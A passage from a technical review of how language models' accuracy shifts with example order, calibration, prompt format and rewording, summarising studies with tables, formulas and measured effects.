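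The table shows the effect with four examples per prompt. It gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over five random sets of examples. In TREC, the model sorts questions into six types, and in CB it judges whether one statement follows from another.

| Task | GPT-3 parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.7 billion | 59.1 ± 10.2 | 79.9 ± 7.8 |
| SST-2 | 175 billion | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |
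| AGNews | 2.7 billion | 43.3 ± 8.3 | 71.1 ± 8.5 |
| AGNews | 175 billion | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| TREC | 2.7 billion | 25.8 ± 11.5 | 38.6 ± 13.2 |
| CB | 175 billion | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |

Zhao and colleagues report that calibration raised accuracy by up to 30 points, which matches the largest model's rise from 43.9% to 73.9% on AGNews with no examples in the prompt. Their results include a larger gain for the same model, also with no examples, from 22.0% to 59.7% on DBPedia. Calibration usually made accuracy steadier as well as higher, but the smaller model's accuracy on TREC and AGNews varied slightly more afterwards.

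The correction is itself sensitive to small changes in wording. On SST-2 with one example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration. Calibrating with "the" as the content-free input raised it to 69.1%, while using "the man" raised it to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues reduced this dependence by averaging over "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker.

Most of the failing orders that Lu and colleagues examined produced very unbalanced answers, which is what a lean would cause. When they calibrated every order of a prompt for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, accuracy rose substantially but still varied widely between orders. Either "N/A" gives a poor estimate of the lean for some orders, or some orders make the model worse at telling the classes apart.

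### Wrong cut-off or lost information

An experiment on newer models distinguishes between these two possibilities. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters on 20 pairs of label words, always with balanced test items. In many cases the model gave almost every item the same label. They then applied several corrections to 45 such cases, all with eight examples in the prompt. Under each correction, the answer is the first label if the log-odds exceed a reference value, and the corrections differ only in how that value is chosen.

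Contextual calibration restored the balance between labels in 16 of the 45 cases. Batch calibration, which uses the average log-odds over the test items as its reference value, restored it in all 45 and recovered accuracy in 36. In those 36, the model could still distinguish the classes, and only the cut-off was wrong. In the other nine, the log-odds held no usable information about the item once Guo and Yuan had subtracted the average.

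Each explanation holds in some cases, but a misplaced cut-off was four times as common as the other. The lean measured on content-free inputs was often in the right direction but much too small. Among the most extreme cases, contextual calibration never worked when that lean was less than 55% of the average lean on real inputs. Batch calibration avoids this problem by measuring the lean on real inputs, but it requires a batch of them. Subtracting the average would also introduce errors if one class were much more common than the other.

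The same experiment gives less support to the three biases. In the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other in ordinary text, the model favoured the more frequent word only 7 times. The label it favoured before seeing any examples was a better predictor, matching the one it favoured with examples in 33 of 45 cases.

Recency did not reliably predict the lean either. When the labels "ancient" and "modern" alternated, ending with "modern", three of the five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. When the same eight examples came in two blocks, with the "modern" ones second, all five models answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. The last label therefore cannot determine the lean alone. In some other combinations, ending an alternating prompt with a label made the model favour that label less. The threshold argument still holds, because it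 requires only that the prompt shift most items in the same direction, whatever the cause.

### Choosing an order by its entropy

Lu and colleagues looked for a way to pick a good order without labelled test items, instead of correcting a bad one. They first used each of the 24 orders of four examples as a prompt and had the model generate a new review and a label. They pooled these reviews into a probing set, *D*, and discarded the labels, which might be wrong. They then ran every order on every review in *D*.

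Global entropy, or GlobalE, measures how evenly an order distributes its answers. If *p*ₘ(*v*) is the share of the probing set to which the model gives label *v* under order *m*, then

GlobalEₘ = −Σᵥ *p*ₘ(*v*) log *p*ₘ(*v*).

With two labels and natural logarithms, an even split scores 0.69, a 90/10 split scores 0.33, and an order that always produces the same answer scores 0. Local entropy, or LocalE, measures how unsure the model is about individual reviews. If *p*ᵢₘ(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to label *v* for review *i*, then

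LocalEₘ = −(1/|*D*|) Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*ᵢₘ(*v*) log *p*ᵢₘ(*v*).

A review on which the model is split 55/45 contributes 0.69 to the sum, and one split 99/1 contributes 0.06. Lu and colleagues prefer orders with a high LocalE because they suspect a model with near-certain predictions on every review is favoring a label regardless of the text.

GlobalE and LocalE each kept the four orders with the highest entropy. Across eleven tasks and six model sizes, the orders GlobalE chose were on average 13% more accurate than an average order, and those LocalE chose were 9.6% more accurate. These gains are relative, so a 13% gain raises a score of 60% to about 68%.

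On SST-2, GlobalE raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%. The best four orders, which Lu and colleagues identified using the correct labels, averaged 86.1%, so GlobalE achieved more than three quarters of the possible improvement. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, it achieved less than a fifth, raising accuracy from 78.0% to 80.2%, while the best four orders averaged 89.8%.

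Neither formula depends on whether the answers are right. An order that made the model label reviews at random would score close to the maximum on GlobalE. The GPT-2 result therefore suggests that most of the bad orders were bad because they produced unbalanced answers. For the GPT-3 model, either most of the difference between average and good orders had some other cause, or the probing set was a poor guide to balance on real reviews.

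### What later corrections changed

Most later methods still move the cut-off but estimate the model's lean differently. Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts. Guo and Yuan found it did no better than contextual calibration, restoring balance in 16 of the 45 cases. In tests with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, *RBCorr* (2026) found that batch calibration and a new correction usually improved accuracy more than contextual calibration.

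*Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses labels of several tokens, which earlier methods had trouble with. Adjusting for length before calibrating helped most on tasks with many long labels. Guo and Yuan tried this method on 15 of their collapsed cases, and it repaired none.

All these methods apply the same correction to every item that shares a prompt. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the model's bias also depends on the item, so a single correction can miss important variation, but that estimating the bias separately for each item can take too much computation.

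Moving the cut-off cannot help when the model ranks the items badly. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the correction rescale the log-odds as well as shift them. If *m* is the model's log-odds for a class relative to a reference class, the corrected value is *wm* + *b*. Contextual and batch calibration fix *w* at 1 and choose only *b*. A negative *w* reverses the model's preferences, which is useful if the model tends to rank the classes the wrong way round.

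Gundem and colleagues estimate *w* and *b* from the examples in the prompt. They build shorter prompts from some of the examples, in various orders, and test the model on the rest. The fitting also penalises corrections that give different answers when the shorter prompt changes. On SST-5, a version of the film-review task with five grades, this method raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from about 25% to 44% with eight examples. The improvement came from a negative *w*, so a lean was not the model's main fault, at least in this case.

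Calibration methods don't carry over easily to open-ended answers because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, they need a finite set of labels to compare. Zhao and colleagues tried correcting only the first token of the answer on LAMA. With four examples, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 37.4% for the smaller GPT-3 and fell from 62.0% to 61.8% for the largest.

A long answer has no single cut-off, but a small change to the prompt can have a similar effect at each token. If a model always writes the most probable next token and two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny shift in their probabilities can change which one it writes, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Whether the score changes depends on whether both versions of the answer are acceptable.

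### Where the lean comes from

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads pass information between tokens. A head assigns a weight to each token it can access, and the weights add up to one.

This division offers a simple explanation for majority label bias. If a head attends to the labels of similar examples, a label that appears more often receives a larger total share of the attention. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tested the idea in two models by removing the last example with the correct label from each prompt. Attention on that label fell, and attention on the other label rose.

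Recency bias also has identifiable sources. *UniBias* (2024) found attention heads in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 that consistently favoured the last example, whatever its content. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the influence of nearby text grows steadily across layers, and that in the final layer almost all the influence comes from the immediately preceding token. Other research, which Cobbina and Zhou draw on, suggests that models give too much weight to the beginning of a prompt.

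*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes opposing parts of a model that may help to reconcile these findings. The heads that read the examples favour the last position over the first by 0.5 to 0.85 nats, and 24 other heads, which the paper calls brakes, counteract them. With the brakes disabled, the model prefers whichever label came last. If other models work similarly, the position bias in any particular prompt is a small difference between two larger effects, so its direction could easily vary between models and prompts, as it did in Guo and Yuan's experiment.

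These mechanisms shift many items in the same direction so, by the threshold argument, they can produce sudden, large changes in the score. Three broader explanations of sensitivity do not depend on labels, but it is less clear that they account for such changes.

#### Reading from left to right

In most language models, each token can attend only to tokens before it. The model therefore processes the first example in a prompt without using the others, but can use all of them when it processes the last. Moving an example changes the model's internal representation of it, even though its words stay the same.

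Xiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models*, compared causal language models with the Flan family, whose members let all the tokens of the prompt attend to each other. They gave each test item ten examples in 20 different orders. Among the SST-5 items that each model got right by majority vote, a 13-billion-parameter Llama got 58.4% wrong in at least one order, and Flan-T5-XXL got 6.7% wrong. On MMLU, the shares were 19.5% and 11.1%.

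The models differ in their training as well as in how they process the prompt, and although Flan-T5-XXL was steady on SST-5, its majority-vote accuracy was only 36.4%, against 48.3% for the Llama. However, Xiang and colleagues found a matching difference inside two smaller models. As they moved an example through the prompt, the similarity between its representations usually stayed above 0.90 in Flan-T5-XL but fell as low as 0.55 in the smaller Llama.

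Left-to-right reading helps to explain why order matters, but it does not predict how much a particular swap will change the score. It also is not necessary for a small change in the prompt to cause a large change in the score. Three of the models that Guo and Yuan tested were diffusion models, which fill in masked text and can read in both directions. These models also gave one label to nearly every item, and reordering the examples could change which label.

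#### A bound from calculus

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the later layers of a model as a smooth function of its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at a given layer. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(*y*) be the probability of the right answer. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope at one point, gives

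log π(*y* | **h**₁) − log π(*y* | **h**₀) ≈ ∇log π(*y* | **h**₀) · (**h**₁ − **h**₀).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side is at most ‖∇log π(*y* | **h**₀)‖ × ‖**h**₁ − **h**₀‖, the steepness of the function multiplied by the distance between the two states. If this product is small, the two prompts are sure to give similar probabilities.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven models with up to four billion parameters, using twelve templates for each question. The distance tended to grow from layer to layer, and in the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 it rose from nearly zero to about 70. The slope became gentler, but not enough to keep the product small. In an image classifier they examined for comparison, images of the same kind moved closer together through most of the layers.

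To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, the researchers copied the hidden state from one prompt into the other partway through the computation. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, the average difference between the prompts in the right answer's log-probability fell from 2.49 nats without copying to 1.66 with a copy a quarter of the way through, and to 0.73 with a copy three quarters of the way through. A difference of 2.49 nats means one prompt makes the right answer about twelve times as probable as the other does, while 0.73 nats means about twice as probable. Copying the complete state would make the outputs identical, so some reduction is almost inevitable and the result is less informative than it seems.

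The bound also gives only an upper limit on the change in probability. Even when the product is large, the actual change may be small, because the prompts may differ in a direction that hardly affects the answer. The approximation holds only for small distances, and 70 may well be too far. The analysis best explains average sensitivity. Within each family, models with a higher average bound changed their answers more often.

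Liu and Chu also found that, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2, the choice of template explained more of the variation in the output scores than the choice of question did. This finding bears more directly on cliffs, because the threshold argument depends on an effect that all questions share. However, some of their templates end with "Answer:" and others stop after the options. Without that cue, a model may be about to write something other than a letter, which would lower the scores of all the options without changing which one is highest.

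#### Interactions between words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break a model's output down into contributions from combinations of words. Their example is the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner, though neither word has that meaning alone. Let *v* be the log-odds of the right answer when the model sees only certain words and the rest are masked. The interaction between the two words is *v*(green, hand) − *v*(green) − *v*(hand) + *v*(neither). Larger sets of words have similar formulas, and all the interactions add up exactly to the model's output.

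Qin and colleagues calculated these interactions for 50 open models under five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. When changing the template altered the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% stayed about the same. Most were unstable even when the answer did not change.

The score for this instability is 0 if every interaction stays the same and 2 if every one reverses. The models ranged from 1.27, for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to 1.75, for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral. Scores were lower for larger models, for models trained to follow instructions, and for prompts with examples. They were higher for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. In each comparison, the biggest difference was in interactions between a few words, while interactions between many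 words remained unstable.

Part of that last result may come from the arithmetic of the formula, which adds and subtracts 2^*k* outputs for *k* words. If a new template disturbs each output independently, the disturbance in the total grows with the square root of the number of outputs. It is twice the disturbance in a single output for two words and 16 times for eight. Interactions between many words would then look unstable even if all the outputs were equally stable.

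The scores track behaviour on average, since models with less stable interactions gave less consistent answers. They explain individual cliffs poorly, because most interactions also change when the answer stays the same. They also don't measure the kind of interaction that makes an NK landscape rugged. *K* describes how much the effect of one prompt edit depends on the other edits, whereas Qin and colleagues kept the template fixed and measured interactions between the words of the question and its options. Measuring *K* for prompts would mean making two edits separately and then together, and checking whether their effects on the score add up.

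## Changing format or wording while keeping the meaning

Reordering a prompt's examples keeps the same words, but people who revise prompts also change the punctuation, labels and phrasing, which makes it harder to be sure that the old and new versions ask for the same thing. For format, a researcher can settle this in advance by listing which separators, spaces and capitals count as interchangeable. No such list exists for wording, so people have to judge whether "create a word" and "create a term" are the same request. If they aren't, a model that answers them differently hasn't made a mistake.

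### Formats that are equivalent by design

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar that builds prompt formats out of fields. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Other rules join the fields with a line break or another divider, and number list items as A, B, C or I, II, III, in round or square brackets. Two formats are equivalent if the grammar builds them by the same rules from the same descriptors. "Passage" can become "PASSAGE" but not "Text", so equivalent formats differ from each other far less than the 15 formats that Zhao and colleagues used.

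They took 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. The model picks from several options in 19 of the tasks and assigns a class in the other 34. They kept the examples and their order fixed, and tested three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of the seven-billion-parameter Falcon, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, so on a typical task an arbitrary format scores within a few points of the average. But a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting, and the largest spread was 76 points, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

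Testing more formats can only widen the spread. Going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The table shows Sclar and colleagues' results with 320 formats, in percentage points across the 53 tasks.

| Model | Median spread | Mean spread | Top quarter of tasks | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 17.1 | 22.1 | 29.2 or more | 87.6 |
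| GPT-3.5 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 14.8 or more | 56.2 |

Llama 2's answer was the valid option with the highest probability. GPT-3.5's full probabilities were not available, so its written reply had to begin with the expected answer to count as correct. This stricter rule produced larger spreads in the open models, which makes GPT-3.5's smaller spreads more impressive.

Single edits usually did little. Sclar and colleagues sampled 30 one-element changes per task, such as a new separator. With scoring by probability, 11% of the changes moved accuracy by five points or more, and under the stricter scoring rule 24% did. In rare cases the effect was very large. On a task of sorting passages into four types of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing among four equally common types would give 25%, so a score of 4.3% suggests a systematic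 error, such as strongly favoring a rare type.

Few formatting choices worked well in general. Across 500 random formats on each of 31 tasks, capitalization hardly predicted accuracy, though in one format switching from capitals to lower case raised it by ten points. The separator and the numbering style predicted accuracy best. In 43% of the tasks, the middle halves of the accuracy distributions for at least two separators did not overlap. If capitalization matters in some formats and not in others, the choices interact, as they do in Kauffman and Weinberger's model when *K* is above zero. This is only indirect evidence of interaction, because some of the variation must come from the other settings.

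Format also affected which model scored higher. When one model beat another by at least two points in one format, the order reversed by at least two points in another format about 14% of the time. This rate held when comparing the two larger Llama 2 models with each other and the smallest Llama 2 with Falcon. For the two larger Llama 2 models, both the original lead and the reversed lead were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals.

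### How the search for the extremes works

Running 320 formats on 1,000 items each would take 320,000 runs per task. FormatSpread, Sclar and colleagues' program, treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who wants to find the slot machine that pays best without wasting many coins on the others. Here each format is a machine, and each test item is a coin.

The program uses Thompson sampling. If a format has given *S* right answers on *N* items, the program models the format's accuracy with the distribution Beta(*α* + *S*, *β* + *N* − *S*), where *α* and *β* encode the prior assumptions. In each round it draws a random number from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on 20 new items and updates that format's distribution. It uses half its evaluation budget to find the best format this way and the other half to find the worst,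 by picking the lowest draw instead.

Suppose one format has 14 right answers out of 20 and another has 8, and *α* and *β* are both 1. The program then draws the higher number for the second format only about 3% of the time, so it rarely tests that format on more items while looking for the best. An untested format has a wide distribution, so the program can still draw a high number for it and test it.

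With 51,200 runs, 16% of the number needed for a full evaluation, Thompson sampling found a pair of formats whose true spread was on average within one point of the maximum. Dividing the same number of runs equally among the formats came within four points. The program can miss the most extreme formats, so when it is wrong, it underestimates the maximum spread.

The procedure doesn't use information about which formats are neighbours, so a good result for one format doesn't raise the estimate for another that differs by one colon. Sclar and colleagues base this choice on a separate test of successive edits.

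### Rewording the instruction

The largest study of wording before 2025 was *State of What Art?* by Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024). They used GPT-3.5 to write about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions, often around 200 per task, and had people check them. They then tested 16 open models of up to 15 billion parameters on 100 items per instruction, and ran a smaller test on four OpenAI models.

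They mainly wanted to know whether the models would rank in the same order under different wordings. Kendall's *W* measures this agreement, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder tasks. On one of the harder tasks, a model that ranked first under one paraphrase ranked ninth under another.

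Mizrahi and colleagues also report the effects of very small changes in wording, which bear more directly on smoothness. They give the average change in accuracy for each of the 16 models after each of 22 common edits, such as replacing "create" with "write" or adding a full stop. The average change was two points or less in about half of the 352 combinations of edit and model, and ten points or more in about a fifth. Individual pairs of prompts may differ by more than these averages, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

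Large changes in accuracy were rarely in the same direction for every model. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of one Flan-T5 model by 28 points on average and raised that of a larger one by 46. For Falcon, changing "contain" to "have" in one instruction cut accuracy from 81% to 19%. On a rhyming task, Falcon reached 74% with its best instruction but averaged 17% across instructions, so most wordings worked badly and a few worked well.

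GPT-3.5's accuracy at comparing the lengths of two words rose from 4% to 70% when the prompt put the words in quotation marks. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scoring script may have rejected most of the model's replies to the prompt without quotation marks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) raises the broader question of whether prompt sensitivity results from how researchers evaluate models.

### When a paraphrase changes the task

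Two wordings of an item with one right answer set the same task if that answer is right under both. In that case, a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once. Some of the most striking examples in Mizrahi and colleagues' tables may fail this test. Changing "create a word that excludes the letter" to "create a term" lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 81% to 42%. A term can be a phrase, so a two-word reply could follow the instruction and still fail a script that checks for a single word.

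Even a punctuation mark can change the task. One of their prompts asks which word is a rhyme for a given word, followed by a comma and two options. Because of the comma, the prompt can be read as asking for a rhyme for any of the three words. Replacing it with a colon removes the ambiguity, and an older OpenAI model's score rose from 8% to 85%. Format changes therefore keep the meaning only when someone restricts them to harmless ones, as Sclar's grammar tries to do.

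The human checkers rejected 10% of the automatic paraphrases for the simple tasks and about 16% for the harder ones. Removing the rejected paraphrases barely changed the models' rankings, so faulty paraphrases do not explain why rankings depend on wording. They could still explain some extreme scores, since a single paraphrase that changes the task can produce the lowest score among 200.

Human-written templates have the same problem. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) removed several from a widely used collection before measuring sensitivity. Some turned a sentence-completion task into topic classification. Another had the model identify what "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" asks for, and the expected reply was "other location", a category name that did not appear in the prompt. Keeping such templates would have made every model look more sensitive than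 it was.

Checking whether the answer stays the same doesn't work for open-ended tasks, because two different answers can both be good. A request to "envision" something may reasonably produce a more fanciful reply than a request to describe it. In these tasks, rewording the prompt reveals a fault in the model only if it changes the quality of the reply.

### One question at a time

The results so far are averages over many test items, so gains on some items can cancel out losses on others, as with reordering. If a model answers only the first 50 of 100 questions correctly with one prompt and only the last 50 with another, the spread in accuracy is zero even though the outcome of every question has changed.

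Sadrieh separates the effect of templates on average scores from their effect on individual questions. The global span is the difference between the best and worst template's average score. The local span is the difference between the best and worst result on each question, averaged over questions. The global span can never be larger than the local span, because picking the best template separately for each question always does at least as well as picking one for all of them. The fraction 1 − global/local is the share of the local span that a fixed ranking of templates cannot account for.

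Across 11 test sets and four models with up to eight billion parameters, this fraction averaged 54%. It exceeded 70% on two kinds of task but was only 15% on a sentence-completion set, where a few templates did badly on nearly every question. Someone asking a single question is exposed to the whole local span, but a prompt landscape is defined by expected scores over a task, so only the changes that remain after averaging can make it rugged.

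In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote ten paraphrases of each user request in a set. GPT-4 judged how often a model's reply beat a reference reply, which also came from GPT-4. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 29.2% on average. It scored 54.9% when only the best of the 11 versions of each request was counted, and 9.4% when only the worst was counted.

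The 45-point gap is larger than the usual effect of a change in wording, because it compares the best and worst of 11 versions of each request. With only two versions of each request, the average gap was 16 points. That is still a large effect, but it is the effect on the reply to a single request. Because the best version was chosen separately for each request, nobody could reach 54.9% by adopting one style of phrasing.

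Cao and colleagues also could not find a way to predict which wording would work better. They tried using the probability the model assigned to the prompt's text, and they trained a small network on the model's internal states, which did little better than chance. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter model to choose between the best and worst versions of a request, it chose the better one 59% of the time, while the smaller models did so about 50% of the time. Having the model rewrite the requests for its own use lowered average scores by 10 to 14 points.

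Two indices summarise sensitivity at this level. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages the absolute difference in score over all pairs of prompts for a question, then averages over questions. When answers are either right or wrong, the result is the chance that the model succeeds with one of two randomly chosen prompts and fails with the other. If the model answers a question correctly with 11 of 12 prompts, 11 of the 66 pairs differ and the index for that question is 0.17. An even split gives 0.55.

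POSIX, the index that Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, propose, ignores correctness and looks at probabilities. Let *x*₁, …, *x*_N be prompts with the same intent, *y*_j the model's response to *x*_j, and *L*_j the number of tokens in that response. The index for this set of prompts is

ψ = (1/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/*L*_j) |log P(*y*_j | *x*ᵢ) − log P(*y*_j | *x*_j)|.

POSIX measures, on a log scale, how much the probability of a response changes per token when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it, averaged over a dataset. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on MMLU, changing the template gave a score of 1.11, roughly a threefold change in probability per token, while paraphrasing the question gave 0.11, a change of about 12%.

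Chatterjee and colleagues found that, on MMLU, changing the prompt template had a larger effect than paraphrasing for all eight models they tested. On open-ended requests, paraphrasing had the larger effect for seven of the eight. Their index of prompt sensitivity does not measure correctness, so a high value does not imply a large change in score.

### Evidence from newer models

Studies up to 2024 found that effects were typically modest but sometimes very large, mostly in models that are now several generations old. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, used 12,000 instructions and ten rewrites of each, for a total of 132,000 prompts. One model rewrote the instructions, another answered them and a third scored the answers from 1 to 100. Scores for different versions of the same instruction had an average standard deviation of 8.7 to 14.2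 points, depending on the kind of task.

These figures do not isolate the effect of wording, because only two of the ten rewrites were plain paraphrases. Two others changed the style, for instance to legal contract language, and the other six added irrelevant text, typing errors or vague words such as "roughly". The scoring also exaggerated the differences, because the judge saw all 11 answers together, with instructions to use the full scale and to give different scores to answers that differed even slightly.

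Xie and colleagues report a "scaling law" in which instructions with higher average scores have scores that vary less between versions. This variation accounts for 70% of the differences in average score. Much of the relationship could be arithmetic, because a single failure both lowers the average and increases the variation. If ten versions score 93 and an eleventh scores 40, the average falls to 88 and the standard deviation rises from zero to about 15. Any set of good answers with occasional failures would show the same pattern, whatever caused the failures.

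To reduce this variation, they add technical terms and explicit directions to an instruction. On coding tasks, this cut the standard deviation from 13.0 to 7.7 points and raised the average score from 77.2 to 83.2. In one example, a request to sort a list became a request to sort it with QuickSort. The new prompt's results vary less partly because it permits fewer answers. In creative writing, similar additions halved the variation but lowered the average by six points.

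*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) warns that minor rephrasing can change clinical advice, but the measured effects are small. The share of valid responses fell from about 99% to 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to about 94% after changes described as syntactic. The conclusion calls this a fall in accuracy, although the paper measured the proportion of valid responses. The tests used only 100 questions, so the larger fall amounts to five or six replies, and the models were older ones such as GPT-3.5. One of the synonym swaps also changed the meaning, replacing "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

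Much of the evidence on current models comes from checks inside papers about other subjects, and several of these checks found little effect on averages. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a forecasting system built around a language model, in which rewording the rules for using tools changed accuracy by 0.2, −2.0 and 1.7 points on three datasets. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) checked meaning more strictly than most, requiring two judges to agree that a paraphrase kept the sense and all the constraints of the original. Over 262 prompt pairs, none of four models showed a statistically reliable shift in the choices the paper studies.

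Rewording a prompt can still change individual answers. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite labeled 1,000 work tasks by whether AI could affect them. Under three rewordings of its instructions, 11% to 16% of the yes-or-no labels differed from the original labels, while nearly all the finer ratings stayed within one level of the original ratings. On the finer ratings, the three rewordings, all written by one model, agreed with one another slightly better than with the original, so they may have shifted the task slightly in the same direction.

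We can judge whether such shifts are large by comparing them with the effect of something that should matter. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) made this comparison for five multimodal models under various kinds of pressure to abandon a correct answer. The standard deviation in log-odds was 2.1 times as large across kinds of pressure as across wordings of the same kind, so wording had a smaller effect, though far from a negligible one.

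Larger effects appear in creative writing. *AlienBench* (2026) tested five rewordings of a request to imagine alien life, collecting ten responses per wording from each model. Mistral Large 4, the most sensitive model tested, averaged 5.16 on the paper's novelty scale with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the others. In a creative task, some of this change may be a reasonable response to different words.

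The closest test of current reasoning models is *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which examines models that read images and text and assign a reward to a recorded sequence of actions. For this kind of judgement, letting the model reason before answering did not consistently reduce its sensitivity to the wording of the instruction. Reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash, a large Qwen3 model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive, but GPT-5.1 less so.

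Models that judge other models' answers pose a similar problem, and there is no established way to prompt them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judging prompts on six features, including whether they gave the judge a role and used commands. None of the features consistently raised agreement between models.

### What makes a model less sensitive

Studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to these changes. Zhuo and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was the steadiest of eight open models, but that three sizes of Qwen1.5 were about equally sensitive. In Sadrieh's study, eight-billion-parameter models varied much less from template to template on each question than models with one billion parameters or fewer. In Cao's experiment, by contrast, the standard deviation for Llama 2 rose from 13.3 points at seven billion parameters to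 15.6 at 70 billion. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* also found that larger models tended to be more sensitive within the families it tested.

Part of the disagreement may come from how difficult the tests were. Scores can vary most when a model succeeds about half the time, and least when it nearly always fails or succeeds. Average scores in Cao's test were low, so better models scored closer to the middle of the scale. On the easier tests in *ProSA*, better models scored closer to the top, and sensitivity fell almost in line with rising accuracy. The same improvement in ability could therefore look like a loss of robustness in Cao's test and a gain in *ProSA*.

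Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good replies, has not reliably reduced this sensitivity either. The tuned version of Falcon still performed very differently across formats. Chatterjee and colleagues compared four models with their tuned versions on open-ended requests, and in all four pairs the tuned version was more sensitive to paraphrase. Their index may partly explain this result, because tuning often concentrates probability on fewer replies, which would enlarge the ratios the index measures.

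Both Zhuo and colleagues and Chatterjee and colleagues found that adding a single solved example usually made a model much less sensitive to prompt changes. Sclar and colleagues found that examples did not remove the spread, but they compared one example with five, so the results conflict less than they seem to. In their tests of the largest Llama 2, a quarter of tasks had a spread of at least 29 points with one example and at least 31 with five. Most of the benefit may come from the first example, which shows the model what form the answer should take.

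Combining several wordings can also help. When Cao and colleagues averaged the model's next-word probabilities over all 11 versions of a request, the largest Llama 2 scored 31.4%, slightly above its average for a single version and far above its score on the worst version. However, the method takes several times as much computation, and it lowered the average score of the 13-billion-parameter model by 6.7 points.

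The alternative is to train a model to ignore phrasing, usually by training it on several phrasings of each item. Sadrieh found that these phrasings interfere with one another. Training adjusts each parameter up or down to make the right answer more probable. For 57% of the parameters in a one-billion-parameter Llama, at least two phrasings produced opposite adjustments, and averaging the adjustments across phrasings shrank the overall adjustment by about a fifth.

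One of the thesis's methods, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest fifth of each phrasing's adjustments. For each parameter, it then averages only the adjustments in the direction with the larger total size. On tasks not used in training, this roughly halved the variation per question in the two smallest models. It did not do so in the two eight-billion-parameter models, where training changed only a small set of added weights. Mixing all the phrasings in random order gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably reduce variation.

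Even after training, the gap between the best and worst template was 34% of the average score for the larger Llama model and 57% for the smaller one. Making a model more consistent also doesn't always make it more accurate. Of six questions that a model still answered inconsistently after ordinary training, Prompt-TIES made the answers unanimous on four, but on one of those four every answer was wrong.

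## How much is scoring method and noise

A prompt's score depends on the model's answers, the rule used to mark them, and which items happen to be in the test. A strict rule can mark a correct answer wrong because a new template changed its format, and equally good prompts can score differently by chance on a small test. Either effect could make scores vary between prompts even if the model's true accuracy did not.

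### The artefact argument

*Flaw or Artifact?*, published in September 2025, blames marking rules for most of the reported sensitivity. Its argument has four premises:

1. Earlier studies typically marked answers by rigid rules, which compare the probabilities of the option labels or search the reply for a fixed pattern.
2. A new template can change the form of a correct answer, and a rigid rule may then mark it wrong.
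3. A language model acting as a judge can tell whether a reply matches the reference answer, whatever its form.
4. When a judge does the marking, scores and rankings barely change between templates.

If all four hold, most of the variation came from the rules.

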